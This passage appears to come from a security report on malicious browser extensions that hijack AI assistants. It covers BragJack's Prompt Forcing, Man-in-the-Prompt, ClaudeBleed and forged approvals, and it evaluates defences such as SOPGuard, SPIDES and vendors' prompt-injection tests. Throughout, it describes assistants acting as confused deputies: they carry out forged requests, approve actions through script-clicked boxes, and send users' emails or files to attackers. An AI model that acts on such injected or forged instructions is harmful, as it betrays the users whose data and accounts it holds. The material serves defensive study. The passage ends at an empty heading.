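An extension normally needs the user's help to read local files, and a website has to ask before using the camera. The panel let the extension avoid both checks. It also let the extension take screenshots of websites it had no permission to read. For example, an extension with access only to Gemini's website couldn't read a bank statement in another tab, but it could take a screenshot of it.

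The phishing demonstration resembles SquareX's fake sidebar, except that Unit 42's extension put false content in Chrome's real panel. A careful user might have noticed that SquareX's copy was inside a web page, but checking that Chrome's panel was genuine would not have helped.

The user had to click the Gemini button to start the assistant, but the attack needed no further action from them. People who use Gemini regularly click that button anyway.

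### From discovery to publication

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026. Unit 42 waited until March to publish, which gave browsers time to update.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Unit 42 also called it high severity, and argued that security specialists often pay little attention to extension attacks because the victim must first install something. It said built-in assistants make these attacks more serious because a malicious extension can now gain much more. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a browser designed to prevent such attacks and advertises it in the same article. But Google confirmed the flaw, so the evidence that it existed doesn't come from Unit 42 alone.

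Malwarebytes saw a wider problem in AI browsers "stepping outside long‑standing isolation boundaries". Google's patch fixed only the Gemini panel in Chrome, but other companies had also connected a web page to a powerful assistant. Weizman tested four of their products next.

### The same weakness in five products

Forever Security describes each of the five assistants as having a "brain", the language model on the assistant maker's servers, and a "body", the browser software that can view the screen and act, for instance by opening files or operating websites. The body accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome or perplexity.ai in Comet.

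This protects the assistant from other websites but not from an extension that can change the trusted page. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), Weizman's extension inserted its own code into that page and used it to send commands to the body, which responded as though they had come from the assistant's developer.

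ClaudeBleed depended on the same mistake. BragJack suggests that several companies made it independently, since their products use different models.

The results varied considerably:

| Product | Entry point | What Forever Security demonstrated | Vendor's response | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | gemini.google.com, inside the panel | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 reward; CVE-2026-0628 | Fixed in January, in version 143.0.7499.192 |
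| Comet | perplexity.ai | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | $7,000 reward; no CVE | Unclear |
| Edge | The page its assistant trusts | Control of the agent | $5,000 reward; CVE-2026-55945 | Fixed in July, in version 150.0.4078.48 |
| Opera Neon | The page its assistant trusts | Control of the agent | $900 reward; no CVE | Unclear |
| Claude in Chrome | The page its assistant trusts | Control of the agent | $600 reward; no CVE | Unclear |

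The BragJack targets were assistants built into four browsers and one extension, Claude in Chrome, although Loupia (2026), in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, describes all five as built into major browsers. An attack on Claude in Chrome affects only people who have installed that extension, while Google and Microsoft distribute their assistants with the browser.

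All five companies considered the reports worth paying for, but the rewards are a poor guide to how dangerous each flaw was, because every company sets its own rates. A reward also doesn't prove that the company has fixed the problem. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) credits only Google and Microsoft with patches, and *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (窓の杜, 2026), from a Japanese software news site, lists only Chrome and Edge as fixed. People who use the other three products therefore can't assume they are protected.

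The evidence is also weaker for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Google and Microsoft both publicly confirmed a flaw, but The Hacker News notes that the findings for these three rest on Forever Security's own account.

### Prompt Forcing

Forever Security calls its method of controlling the agents "Prompt Forcing". Trent explains that the extension gives the agent a complete instruction rather than planting text that the agent might come across. In one demonstration, the extension made an agent summarise the user's emails and send the information out. Trent doesn't name the product.

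Planted text has to compete with the user's real request, and vendors train their models to ignore such text. With Prompt Forcing, no other request competes with the extension's instruction, which arrives through the channel that the assistant's maker uses, so little marks it as suspicious. The model might still refuse a plainly harmful instruction, but probably not an everyday one such as summarising emails.

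Man-in-the-Prompt and Prompt Forcing both supply a complete request, but Prompt Forcing adds access to agents built into the browser, whose chat boxes ordinary content scripts can't reach. These agents can also do more, because they can operate any website where the user is logged in.

Attackers don't need an extension to misuse a browser agent. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that another security company, Zenity Labs, made five assistants act against their users with an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post. Zenity presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, and four of its five targets were also in the BragJack tests. Planted text can reach anyone whose agent reads it, whereas Prompt Forcing works only on people who have the malicious extension. However, Prompt Forcing lets the attackers choose the task and when it starts.

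### Using the agent and using its powers

The word "hijack" covers two different attacks in these reports. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension gave instructions to an AI agent, which carried them out, acting as a confused deputy.

In Chrome, the extension's code ran inside the panel and called the functions for files, screenshots and the camera directly, so no language model had to read an instruction or decide whether to follow it. For Chrome, Forever Security does not list control of the AI agent, so Trent's description of Prompt Forcing as BragJack's core technique does not fit the more severe of the two catalogued flaws.

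This affects which safeguards could help. Training a model to recognise malicious instructions could make an attack on an agent harder, but it would make no difference to code that switches on the camera without going through the model. Unit 42 similarly distinguishes between the danger that attackers manipulate an AI browser's assistant with prompts and the danger that a complicated new component brings back old kinds of software flaw. CVE-2026-0628 is of the second kind, so the Chrome attack was not carried out by a hidden-instruction extension.

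Comet was vulnerable in both ways. The extension could command its agent and could also take screenshots, list the websites the user had visited and read files. The researchers reported that a hijacked Comet could read any file on the computer. According to The Hacker News, they considered Comet the worst of the five because Perplexity had designed the whole browser around AI and given the agent broad powers.

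The camera is the only power in the list that Chrome exposed and Comet did not. Such differences come from what each company had connected to its assistant. An extension that takes over a trusted page can do only what the browser allows that page to do, so the same method can produce a minor flaw in one product and a serious one in another. Forever Security's list records what its researchers achieved, so a "no" doesn't prove that a more determined attacker would fail.

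### An advisory that doesn't match the demonstration

The official record of the Edge flaw is hard to reconcile with BragJack. Microsoft (2026) credits Weizman with discovering CVE-2026-55945 and gives the same severity score and fixed version as The Hacker News, but its description of the attack mentions neither extensions nor an AI assistant.

Microsoft classifies the flaw as a race condition, an error that occurs when operations happen in an order the programmers didn't expect. According to its advisory, the attacker has to create deceptive or invisible parts of a form, and the user has to tap twice. That sounds more like a web page tricking people into pressing a hidden button than an attack by an extension. Microsoft also says the flaw could expose the contents of files, but Forever Security lists no access to files in Edge. The advisory also contradicts itself, because its severity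 score is for an attack that requires no action from the user, not two taps.

Microsoft may have attached the wrong description, or the catalogue entry may cover only part of what Weizman reported. Either way, the low score of 4.2 is weak evidence that taking over Edge's agent would do little harm, since Microsoft seems to have scored something else. The mismatch also leaves some doubt about what the July update fixed, although press reports treat it as the fix for BragJack.

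### What the attackers need first

All five attacks require the malicious extension to already be running in the victim's browser. According to Forever Security, the extension needs two permissions, one for changing web pages and one for declarativeNetRequest. Loupia compares them to the permissions people usually give an ad blocker.

The comparison to ad blockers is accurate, but it can make the permissions sound more modest than they are. An ad blocker typically has access to every website, the broadest access that Chrome's install warnings describe. An extension with that access can already read a user's webmail and copy passwords as they are typed, as Rilide does. BragJack mainly adds access to things outside web pages, such as local files and the camera, and an agent that can do the searching. Ad blockers would also suit attackers who buy or take over extensions, because an ad blocker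 would already have both permissions.

It is less clear how much the victim has to do once the extension is installed. The Hacker News writes that the extension could reach each assistant "with a single click", but the same article lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. For Chrome, this is probably because Unit 42 didn't count the click that opens Gemini as part of the attack. If the other products work the same way, people who never open the assistant would be safer than those who use it every day.

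No one has reported criminals using any of these techniques. The Hacker News describes the BragJack findings as demonstrations, and Microsoft had recorded no exploitation of the Edge flaw when it published its advisory in July.

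## What is new and what is not: the cases compared

This table compares the attacks on AI assistants with Rilide, an example of ordinary extension malware, and with the chat-harvesting extensions.

| Case | What the extension supplies | Which model receives it | Whose authority does the harm | Access the extension needs | What the user sees | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rilide | Code | None | The extension's, sometimes with the victim's approval | Every website | Normal pages, forged dialogs, rewritten emails | The attackers' server |
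| Urban VPN and the AITOPIA imitators | Code that copies chats | None | The extension's | AI websites at least | A working VPN or chat sidebar | The publisher's or attackers' server |
| SquareX's fake sidebar | False advice | A separate model | The user's | The pages where it draws the sidebar | A copy of Comet's sidebar | Wherever the advice leads, such as a phishing page |
| Man-in-the-Prompt, ChatGPT | A request | The victim's ChatGPT | ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's website | A background tab, but no chat in the history | A log outside the browser |
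| Man-in-the-Prompt, Gemini | A request | Gemini in Gmail or Docs | Gemini's | Gmail or Docs | A closed or hidden panel | The attackers |
| EviLLM's extension | Flawed code for the clipboard | The attackers' own model | The developer's | ChatGPT's website and the clipboard | A genuine answer, but different code when pasted | Prompts go to the attackers' server |
| ClaudeBleed | Any request, with forged approvals | Claude in Chrome | Claude's | claude.ai | Claude working in its side panel | An outsider, through the victim's Gmail or Drive |
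| Forged click | A click that selects one of nine stored prompts | Claude in Chrome | Claude's | claude.ai | The panel opening, by default with an approval box | It stays in the panel |
| ThisBash Escape | A task, with forged approvals | Claude Desktop | Claude's | claude.ai | Approval boxes that a script presses | None taken in the test |
| BragJack, Gemini in Chrome | Code | None | The panel's | Web pages and declarativeNetRequest | The usual Gemini panel | Not reported |
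| BragJack, the other four products | A complete request | The product's own agent | The agent's | Web pages and declarativeNetRequest | Not reported | In one demonstration, email summaries went to the attackers |

Man-in-the-Prompt, ClaudeBleed, ThisBash Escape and most of BragJack give instructions to the victim's own assistant. The fake sidebar and EviLLM use a different model, and the attack on Gemini in Chrome doesn't need a model. Accounts of these attacks suggest five differences from ordinary extension malware, but none holds for every case.

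### The harmful part can be plain language

A Man-in-the-Prompt extension contains much the same code as a legitimate prompt manager. The harm comes from the request it gives the AI assistant, which the attackers' server can send as an ordinary sentence. ClaudeBleed also used such requests before Anthropic restricted it, as did BragJack's attacks on agents.

Seetharam and colleagues explain that Google's store rules require all of an extension's executable code to be in its package so that reviewers can audit it. A request to an assistant isn't executable code, so a reviewer could read the whole package without learning what the extension will ask the assistant to do.

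Ordinary malware can also receive its commands later, as Rilide does. But Rilide's developers had to write code for each command, which is why an analyst could list them. An assistant can carry out requests that the extension's developers never programmed. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, similarly contrasts older injection attacks, in which an interpreter executes the attackers' input as code, with attacks on language models, which treat everyday language as instructions.

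The attack on Gemini in Chrome inserted JavaScript rather than plain-language instructions. The forged-click attack didn't use instructions written by the attacker either, because Anthropic wrote all nine prompts. Manifold still classified it as indirect prompt injection, according to The Hacker News. Even ClaudeBleed needed code to impersonate Anthropic's website, and investigators can find that code.

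### The assistant acts as a confused deputy

Gemini is a confused deputy when it opens Google Drive files for an extension that can run only on Gmail. Claude in Chrome is one too, and LayerX used the term for ClaudeBleed. ChatGPT is one only if the user has connected it to other accounts or files, because an extension running on the ChatGPT website can read old chats without ChatGPT's help.

In EviLLM, the model that writes the flawed code belongs to the attackers and has no access to the victim's accounts. The developer provides the authority by putting the code into a product, so this is not a confused-deputy attack on an assistant. In the attack on Gemini in Chrome, the confused deputy was the browser rather than the language model, because the browser gave access to the camera and files to code that it wrongly treated as Google's.

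The assistants also accepted forged input for different reasons. Gemini in Gmail receives forged and genuine requests through the same input box, with nothing to indicate who wrote them, because of the way extensions and web pages work together. The Claude problem was a programming mistake. Browsers mark simulated clicks, so Claude's extension could have detected the forged click, but it didn't check.

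Attackers can create a confused deputy without an extension. SecurityWeek describes a Zenity demonstration in which OpenAI's Atlas browser could not press Amazon's final purchase button, so it told Rufus, Amazon's own assistant, to place the order. Ordinary malware has long used people as deputies. Rilide, for example, gets its victims to approve withdrawals. An AI assistant is a more flexible deputy because it can search, summarise and act on request, and attackers don't have to invent a story for each task.

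### Its reach exceeds the extension's own permissions

ClaudeBleed is the clearest example, because access to claude.ai alone let LayerX's extension use Claude on other sites where the user was logged in. According to Chromium, the Claude extension's "debugger" permission can sometimes get around limits on website and file access. Chrome therefore shows a broad warning when someone installs the Claude extension, but doesn't repeat it if they later install LayerX's.

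Man-in-the-Prompt also supports the claim when Gemini opens Drive files, and ThisBash Escape supports it when Claude runs commands on the computer. BragJack supports it less strongly, because an extension with an ad blocker's usual access can already read webmail. Only powers outside web pages, such as reading local files, go beyond what the user allowed.

EviLLM's extension and the chat-harvesting extensions stay within their permissions. EviLLM can still harm people other than the browser's user, because the flawed code may end up in software they use.

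Even without AI, an extension can also do more than it appears able to. LayerX's *Invisible Threats Can Easily Turn a Chrome Extension into a Host-Level RCE* describes one that adds hidden code to programs as the user downloads them. When the user runs the program, the code runs too, outside the browser. LayerX's demonstration only opened the calculator, but attackers could install malware in the same way. LayerX claims the extension has no permissions, although it must have access to the websites that offer the downloads.

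The download attack succeeds only after the user downloads and runs a program, whereas an assistant can act on a request as soon as it arrives, unless an approval step stops it.

### Its activity resembles normal use

The AI service receives a forged prompt from the user's own account, in the normal format. LayerX argues that common corporate tools for preventing data leaks and filtering web traffic can't detect how an extension changes a prompt inside the page. Malwarebytes warns that a Claude in Chrome user may see only a "normal‑looking Claude interaction" or a brief permission prompt. With ClaudeBleed, even the theft can look normal, because the data leaves in an email from the victim's own account.

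Other parts of these attacks are easier to notice. Man-in-the-Prompt opens a background tab and sends the answers to the attackers. The forged click opens Claude's panel when the user hasn't asked for anything.

Ordinary malware can be just as hard to distinguish from normal activity. Supersonic AI sent users' emails to a server through its advertised summary feature. When Seetharam and colleagues looked up that server on VirusTotal, only one of 97 security services flagged it. LayerX's download attack uses legitimate websites and doesn't contact a server for its hidden code. Rilide relays requests through the victim's browser, so a bank may see a familiar device and login.

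This is therefore the weakest of the five differences. Forged prompts do add one complication, because any chat history that survives appears to show the user asking for the stolen data.

### Results vary with the model's response

LayerX's researchers had to repeat their approvals before Claude would act, and had to relabel a button to get around one refusal. The EviLLM researchers needed different instructions for different flaws, because GPT-4o accepted some requests, ignored others and sometimes warned the user.

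An assistant that refuses a malicious instruction at first may not keep refusing if attackers can keep trying. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) used a language model to rewrite malicious web pages after each attempt. All the AI browsers and assistant extensions tested blocked simple attacks, but by the tenth round even the best performers failed in 58 to 74 percent of cases. The attacks were in web pages, so these rates don't apply directly to requests from an extension. Nobody has published comparable success rates for Man-in-the-Prompt or Prompt Forcing.

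Neither the attack on Gemini in Chrome nor Manifold's forged click depended on the model's response. The part of Man-in-the-Prompt that collects file names from Gemini's autocomplete does not depend on it either.

Extensions that hide instructions for AI assistants are less dependable for criminals than ordinary malware, because a model may respond differently to the same request on another day or after an update. An investigator therefore can't tell from the extension's code alone what the attack will achieve. Ordinary malware can also fail unpredictably, for example when Gmail changes its layout and Rilide no longer recognises an email, but an investigator can usually find the cause in the code.

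### An extension on a chat site and a connected mailbox

Suppose a user installs an extension that can run only on an AI chat website. The user has connected the AI assistant to Gmail, so the assistant can search and read their email. The extension itself has no access to Gmail.

| What the attackers want | Ordinary code on the chat site | A hidden instruction on the chat site | Ordinary malware with access to Gmail |
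|---|---|---|---|
| Past AI conversations, including any emails they quote | Yes | Yes | No, unless it can also run on the chat site |
| Emails that the user never discussed with the assistant | No | Yes, if the assistant complies | Yes |
| A login code in a new email | No | Possibly, if the assistant finds it in time | Yes |
| To send mail as the user | No | Only if the connection allows sending and the extension can get past any approval | Yes |
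| The user's Gmail password | No | No | Only if it can also run on Google's login page |

The same-origin policy explains most of the "No" entries for ordinary code. Google's Oliver Dunk told Elderson that a content script that could get around the policy would be a security issue. A hidden instruction doesn't break the policy, because the assistant fetches the mail through its own connection and displays the answer on a page the extension can read.

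The assistant is a convenience for attackers who already have access to Gmail. It could pick out invoices or contracts from years of correspondence, but its answer might omit a message or get a detail wrong, whereas ordinary malware can copy the exact text.

Ordinary malware on the chat site might also reach the mailbox by stealing the user's login. Dunk says scripts in a page should never be able to read cookies marked "HttpOnly", a setting websites use to protect logins. But an extension with host permission for the chat site can request access to Chrome's cookie function and use it to copy the login cookie. The attackers could then try to open the account on their own computer and question the assistant there. The AI company might notice the unfamiliar device, whereas a hidden instruction comes from the user's own browser.

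The mailbox is at risk mainly because the user has connected it to the chat account. Hidden instructions are one way to exploit that connection, and they don't require stealing a login.

The risk can also grow after installation. A user might install the extension in January, when the assistant can't read mail, and connect Gmail to the assistant in March. This doesn't change the extension's permissions, so it shouldn't trigger a new warning from Chrome, but the extension could then use its access to the chat site to reach the mailbox.

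### The case for treating this as an old problem

Sceptics can argue that anyone with a malicious extension is already compromised. The Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) described an extension that records passwords and sends them to a server, long before browsers had AI assistants. Unit 42 acknowledges that extension attacks are "often not considered very interesting".

Browser makers apply similar reasoning when they decide what counts as a security flaw. The Chromium project says that an extension that reads passwords or emails with the user's permission is generally working as intended. When LayerX reported its download attack, Google replied that "social engineering attacks are out of scope for the Chrome threat model". Mozilla, which makes Firefox, replied that an extension with access to all websites can change what they contain, including where links lead. LayerX accepts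 that both replies are technically accurate. SecurityWeek reported that Google also refused to treat Man-in-the-Prompt as a software vulnerability.

The sceptics are largely right about extensions with access to every website. Such an extension can read webmail, copy cookies and record passwords without manipulating a language model. Broad access is also common. Seetharam and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of more than 300,000 extensions, in which 51 percent requested excessive access. Criminals still use these older methods. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes Chrome and Edge extensions that stole saved logins.

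The argument is much weaker for an extension with narrow access. In the mailbox example, ordinary code on the chat site can't read the user's mail, but a hidden instruction might get the assistant to retrieve it. The argument fails for powers that no website permission covers. Google fixed the flaw in Gemini in Chrome and paid for the report, even though the attack required a malicious extension.

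Under Chromium's rule, extensions should have access to user data "if and only if" they have the right permissions. Man-in-the-Prompt shows how hard this rule is to apply to an assistant. The extension uses only its access to Gmail but ends up with files from Google Drive. Google's decision makes sense if the question is whether Chrome worked correctly, but it doesn't follow that the user agreed to share those files.

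A flaw outside the browser maker's threat model may still be another company's responsibility. In 2009, the Chromium Blog distinguished malicious extensions from "benign-but-buggy" ones. ClaudeBleed involved both kinds, and the buggy one was Anthropic's. Chromium tells researchers to report bugs in a particular extension to its developer. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and changed its extension.

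Another reason to doubt that malicious extensions will become the main way to attack assistants is that planted text also reaches people who have never installed one. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity took over accounts on several websites through Claude's extension, and one version of the attack began with a malicious email.

### Have criminals used hidden-instruction extensions?

No confirmed case of criminals using an extension to hide instructions for AI assistants was publicly known by early December 2026. The reports on Man-in-the-Prompt, EviLLM, ClaudeBleed, the forged click and ThisBash Escape describe tests by researchers, as does The Hacker News's account of BragJack.

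The evidence is much stronger for AI-related crime that doesn't give instructions to the victim's assistant. Microsoft describes an extension modelled on products such as AITOPIA that passively collected page addresses and parts of AI chats. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes a campaign of fake AI assistants with 260,000 Chrome users. These extensions loaded their interfaces from a remote server and gave that server access to sensitive browser functions.

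MITRE ATT&CK's entry on malicious browser extensions lists seven criminal groups or malware families that have used them, and none of the descriptions mentions commands to an AI assistant. The entry is weak evidence about recent attacks because it was last modified in September 2025, before researchers published most of the cases in the table.

*Beware EviLLM* argues that criminals could carry out its attack because they already use malicious language models, malicious extensions and stolen passwords. It cites Cisco Talos, a security research group, which found that attackers used valid accounts in 26 percent of the incidents it handled in 2023. This is good evidence that criminals have the means, but it doesn't show that anyone has combined them this way.

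Criminals may not need hidden instructions. They can use stolen passwords and login cookies immediately, and copied conversations can be valuable too. An attack that depends on a model following hidden instructions would have to offer more than that. Urban VPN's extension could have changed prompts, but researchers found only that it copied them.

Such attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. The AI company would record the request as coming from the user's account, and an extension can delete the chat afterwards. LayerX noted in 2025 that Google had documented attempts to misuse Gemini but had not addressed extensions as a route to users' data, so investigators may not have been looking for attacks of this kind.

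Even when researchers find malicious extensions, it can take them a long time. Urban VPN copied conversations for five months before Koi Security exposed it. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) reports that ShadyPanda spent seven years putting legitimate extensions in browser stores and building trust. A campaign that began using hidden instructions in the second half of 2026 could still be undiscovered.

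## Which defences address which attacks

Extensions can reach AI assistants by several routes, and no single party controls all of them. Browser makers decide which parts of the browser an extension can access, and assistant makers decide which commands their products accept. Stores choose which extensions to publish. Organisations and users choose which ones to install and where they may run.

This table compares defences against four of the attacks. It omits store review, which could catch or miss any of them.

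| Defence | Man-in-the-Prompt | ClaudeBleed | Gemini in Chrome | EviLLM's extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping extensions out of the assistant's panel | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing commands from websites | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approval that a script can't give | Only if reading data requires it | Yes, for the actions it covers | Only if it covers files and the camera | No |
| A same-origin policy for browser agents | No | For some transfers between sites | No | No |
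| Training and filters against planted instructions | Very little | They may block some actions | No | No |
| Blocking extensions on the assistant's website | Yes, but for Gemini this includes Gmail and Docs | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Connecting fewer accounts | It limits the loss | Only if the user also logs out of websites | No | No |

### Closing the routes into an assistant

Google's January 2026 fix blocks extensions from accessing the Gemini panel's traffic. Users lose little, because legitimate extensions rarely need to change that panel. They would lose much more if the same rule applied to a chat website, where it would disable prompt managers and password managers. Google would have to block extensions from all of Gmail to protect the Gemini panel there.

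An assistant maker can move its prompt box from the web page into a browser panel, where content scripts can't reach it. But such panels often have powers that websites lack, so a flaw in one can do more damage. Extensions can still edit the pages the assistant reads.

Claude in Chrome shows why an assistant needs more than a website's address to verify who sent a command. A secret code shared between claude.ai and the Claude extension might not be enough either, because another extension's script can run in the same page and could intercept the code, much as Urban VPN's scripts intercepted prompts. It is safer to refuse commands from websites and accept them only in a panel that other extensions can't enter. This is less convenient, since the website could no longer start a demonstration for a new user.

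Assistant makers can also limit what a command can do. Vardanyan (2025), who founded a company that makes a browser agent, argues in *Building Browser Agents* that program code should set an agent's limits because a model's judgement is too unreliable. Vardanyan also recommends specialised tools over general-purpose agents. Anthropic's list of nine tasks is a limit set in code, and it blocked most of what ClaudeBleed could do, whichever model was running. But the list included reading the user's Gmail, so the forged click could still request that. Removing tasks from the list would make the assistant safer but less useful.

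Checking that a person clicked is easy, and chat websites could apply the same check to typing and pressing Enter. That would stop the simplest form of Man-in-the-Prompt, but it would also block legitimate tools that fill in the prompt box the same way. Attackers might then have their script send the request directly to the AI service. An extension with the "debugger" permission can also produce clicks that the browser treats as real, although Chrome shows a broad warning before installing one.

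### Approvals that a script cannot give

An approval box protects the user only if other extensions can't reach it. In ThisBash Escape, the box was on the website, and a script clicked "Allow".

The protection that approval prompts give also depends on which actions trigger them. At the end of 2025, according to Wiz, Gemini in Chrome asked before making payments, sending messages and entering sensitive sites, and OpenAI's Atlas asked before sending emails and buying things. These rules mostly cover actions that spend money or send something out. A Man-in-the-Prompt extension only needs the assistant to read private files and display an answer, which the extension then copies.

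Asking for approval before the assistant opens any private file would close this gap. However, one question about a project might involve dozens of documents, and people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them. One approval per search would be less tiring but would give the user less detail about what the assistant was going to read.

Users also need an accurate description of what they are approving, because an extension can relabel an action, as Rilide and LayerX's extension both did. A confirmation box that names the file and its recipient would protect users better than one that repeats the label of a button on the page.

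Approvals would not stop EviLLM's extension, because ChatGPT takes no action that needs approval. The best protection in this case is still to scan the code before using it.

### A same-origin policy for browser agents

The ordinary same-origin policy restricts scripts, not an agent that reads one site and then types into another. In 2026 Wang and colleagues proposed SOPGuard, which applies a similar rule to agents. They built it into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, where it works in four steps:

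1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the language model which stored text it used. The summary inherits those labels.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

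The second step is the hardest to get right. SOPGuard could label each summary with every site the agent had visited, but this would cause many false alarms, while a leak can pass unnoticed if the model overlooks a source. Wang and colleagues scored how closely the model's labels matched those of human annotators, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 on text from up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

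The researchers tested the browsers by having agents handle private data on one page and then visit another containing malicious instructions. They used ten types of private page, such as banking and email, and five types of destination, such as Reddit and Google Forms. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written attacks, BrowserOS leaked data in 3 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the pair of pages.

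BrowserOS also leaked data in every run of a test with no attacker, where one page contained another site's page in a frame and the user asked for a summary of everything visible. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained malicious instructions.

SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero in these tests. The agent completed about as many tasks as before and took 2 to 6 percent longer. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling succeeded only slightly more often than the original ones. SOPGuard also makes extra requests to the language model, which adds to the cost of running the agent.

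*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested SOPGuard under much harsher conditions, and 53 to 73 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading untrusted text. It also included leaks within a single site, such as posting private account details in a public comment, which SOPGuard was never meant to stop. These results therefore don't contradict SOPGuard's earlier result of zero, but that zero applies only to a narrow type of leak.

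SPIDES, an alternative defence, relies on labels for individual parts of a page. A shop could mark its customers' reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as private, and SPIDES would hide each from the agent unless the agent needed it. The user has to approve any action that might leak private data or follow from untrusted text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded, and agents completed 67 to 86 percent of ordinary tasks. But website operators would have to add the labels, and users would have to list the sites they trust.

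Neither proposal considers malicious extensions. In SOPGuard's tests, the attacker owns a web page or posts on one, and Zverev and colleagues assume the user and browser are trustworthy. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which describes another defence for browser agents, also assumes an attacker who controls only web content.

SOPGuard should still help when an extension plants instructions in a page, because the extension is then in much the same position as the page's owner. It would help much less against forged requests:

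- In Man-in-the-Prompt, Gemini displays its answer in the panel and types nothing into another site. The extension copies the answer itself, so SOPGuard would have no transfer to check.
- In one ClaudeBleed demonstration, Claude shared a Google Drive file through Drive. In another, it summarised the user's Gmail messages and sent the summary from Gmail. In both cases the data stayed within one origin.
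- If an extension told Claude to paste private GitHub code into an email, the origins would differ and SOPGuard would ask the user.

SPIDES puts its labels in the page's DOM, so an extension with access to the page could probably change "untrusted" to "trusted". SPIDES would also trust a forged request, because it would treat the request as coming from the user.

### What the model makers' tests measure

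Model makers train their models to ignore instructions in web pages and add filters to catch what the models miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test of 110 browser scenarios that the model had not seen in training. Each contained an attack by a professional tester, who had ten attempts. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser.

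Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64 percent) succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which scans incoming content for instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. Filters for hacking and biology sometimes passed the work to older Claude models, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model on November 9. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection, so the September figures may not apply to that model.

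In 2025, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 8.0 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. That test gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, so comparing it directly with the September test would not accurately measure progress.

The zero in September is encouraging, but the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can create false confidence. In a separate test of coding agents without scanning, an attack program trained on the same 40 scenarios succeeded in 57 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1, though all the successes were against an older model that had taken over the work. Scanning the incoming content reduced the success rate to 13 percent.

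The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But it also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Wang and colleagues tested five filters that look for malicious instructions in web pages, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1 percent of the malicious pages but flagged between 6 and 44 percent of harmless ones, depending on the website. BrowseSafe missed between 41 and 64 percent of the malicious pages.

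All these tests measure whether a model keeps to the user's request when a page tells it to do something else. A forged request appears to come from the user, so a model that follows its user perfectly will carry it out. The content scan in auto mode doesn't help either, because it inspects what the agent's tools return, such as a web page, and the forged request doesn't arrive that way.

The classifier that blocks dangerous actions is more likely to catch a forged request if the request would send data out. But people also ask their assistants to send files to new contacts, so a stricter classifier would interrupt more legitimate work.

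Anthropic also tests how models respond to harmful requests from their own users. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 86 percent of requests in 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as surveillance. This test is closer to the case of a forged request, but its tasks were harmful in themselves, unlike a request to summarise the user's mail.

A useful test would have a user and an extension enter the same ordinary requests, then measure how often the product could tell which of them entered each one. If the requests arrive in identical form, model training cannot separate them. The product would need other evidence, such as a check that a person typed the words.

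### What a store reviewer can and cannot see

Google's current extension format, Manifest V3, bans two techniques that attackers used to hide code from reviewers. According to Seetharam and colleagues, an extension may no longer run JavaScript from a remote server or execute a string of text as code.

These rules make some ordinary malware harder to build, but they don't cover plain-language instructions, which attackers can send from their server after the review. Legitimate prompt-manager extensions also need to download text, for example when colleagues share a collection of prompts.

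Attackers have adapted to the new format in other ways. Google encouraged developers to use declarativeNetRequest because it requires an extension to declare its traffic rules in advance and lets it see less of the user's data. Weizman used the same function to take over the Gemini panel.

Reviewers can learn more by running an extension than by reading its code. Seetharam and colleagues describe earlier research systems that used specially built pages to trigger malicious behaviour, or tracked whether private data from a page left the browser. An extension store could similarly run each extension on an imitation chat website. A prompt manager should write in the chat box only when the user chooses a prompt, so reviewers would notice one that entered questions on its own.

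Attackers could defeat such a test by having the extension do nothing until their server sent a question, which might be weeks after the review. A store would have to repeat the test regularly and for every update, and Google's store has about 180,000 extensions. Slower reviews would also delay security fixes.

Store review has a mixed record so far. *Beware EviLLM* notes that many malicious extensions passed the official stores' checks. Urban VPN and one of the AITOPIA imitators even had Featured badges. Store review also does nothing about extensions installed by other means, as Rilide was. Seetharam and colleagues list several other campaigns that persuaded victims to install an extension from outside the store, including one that stole credit card details.

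### What organisations and users can control

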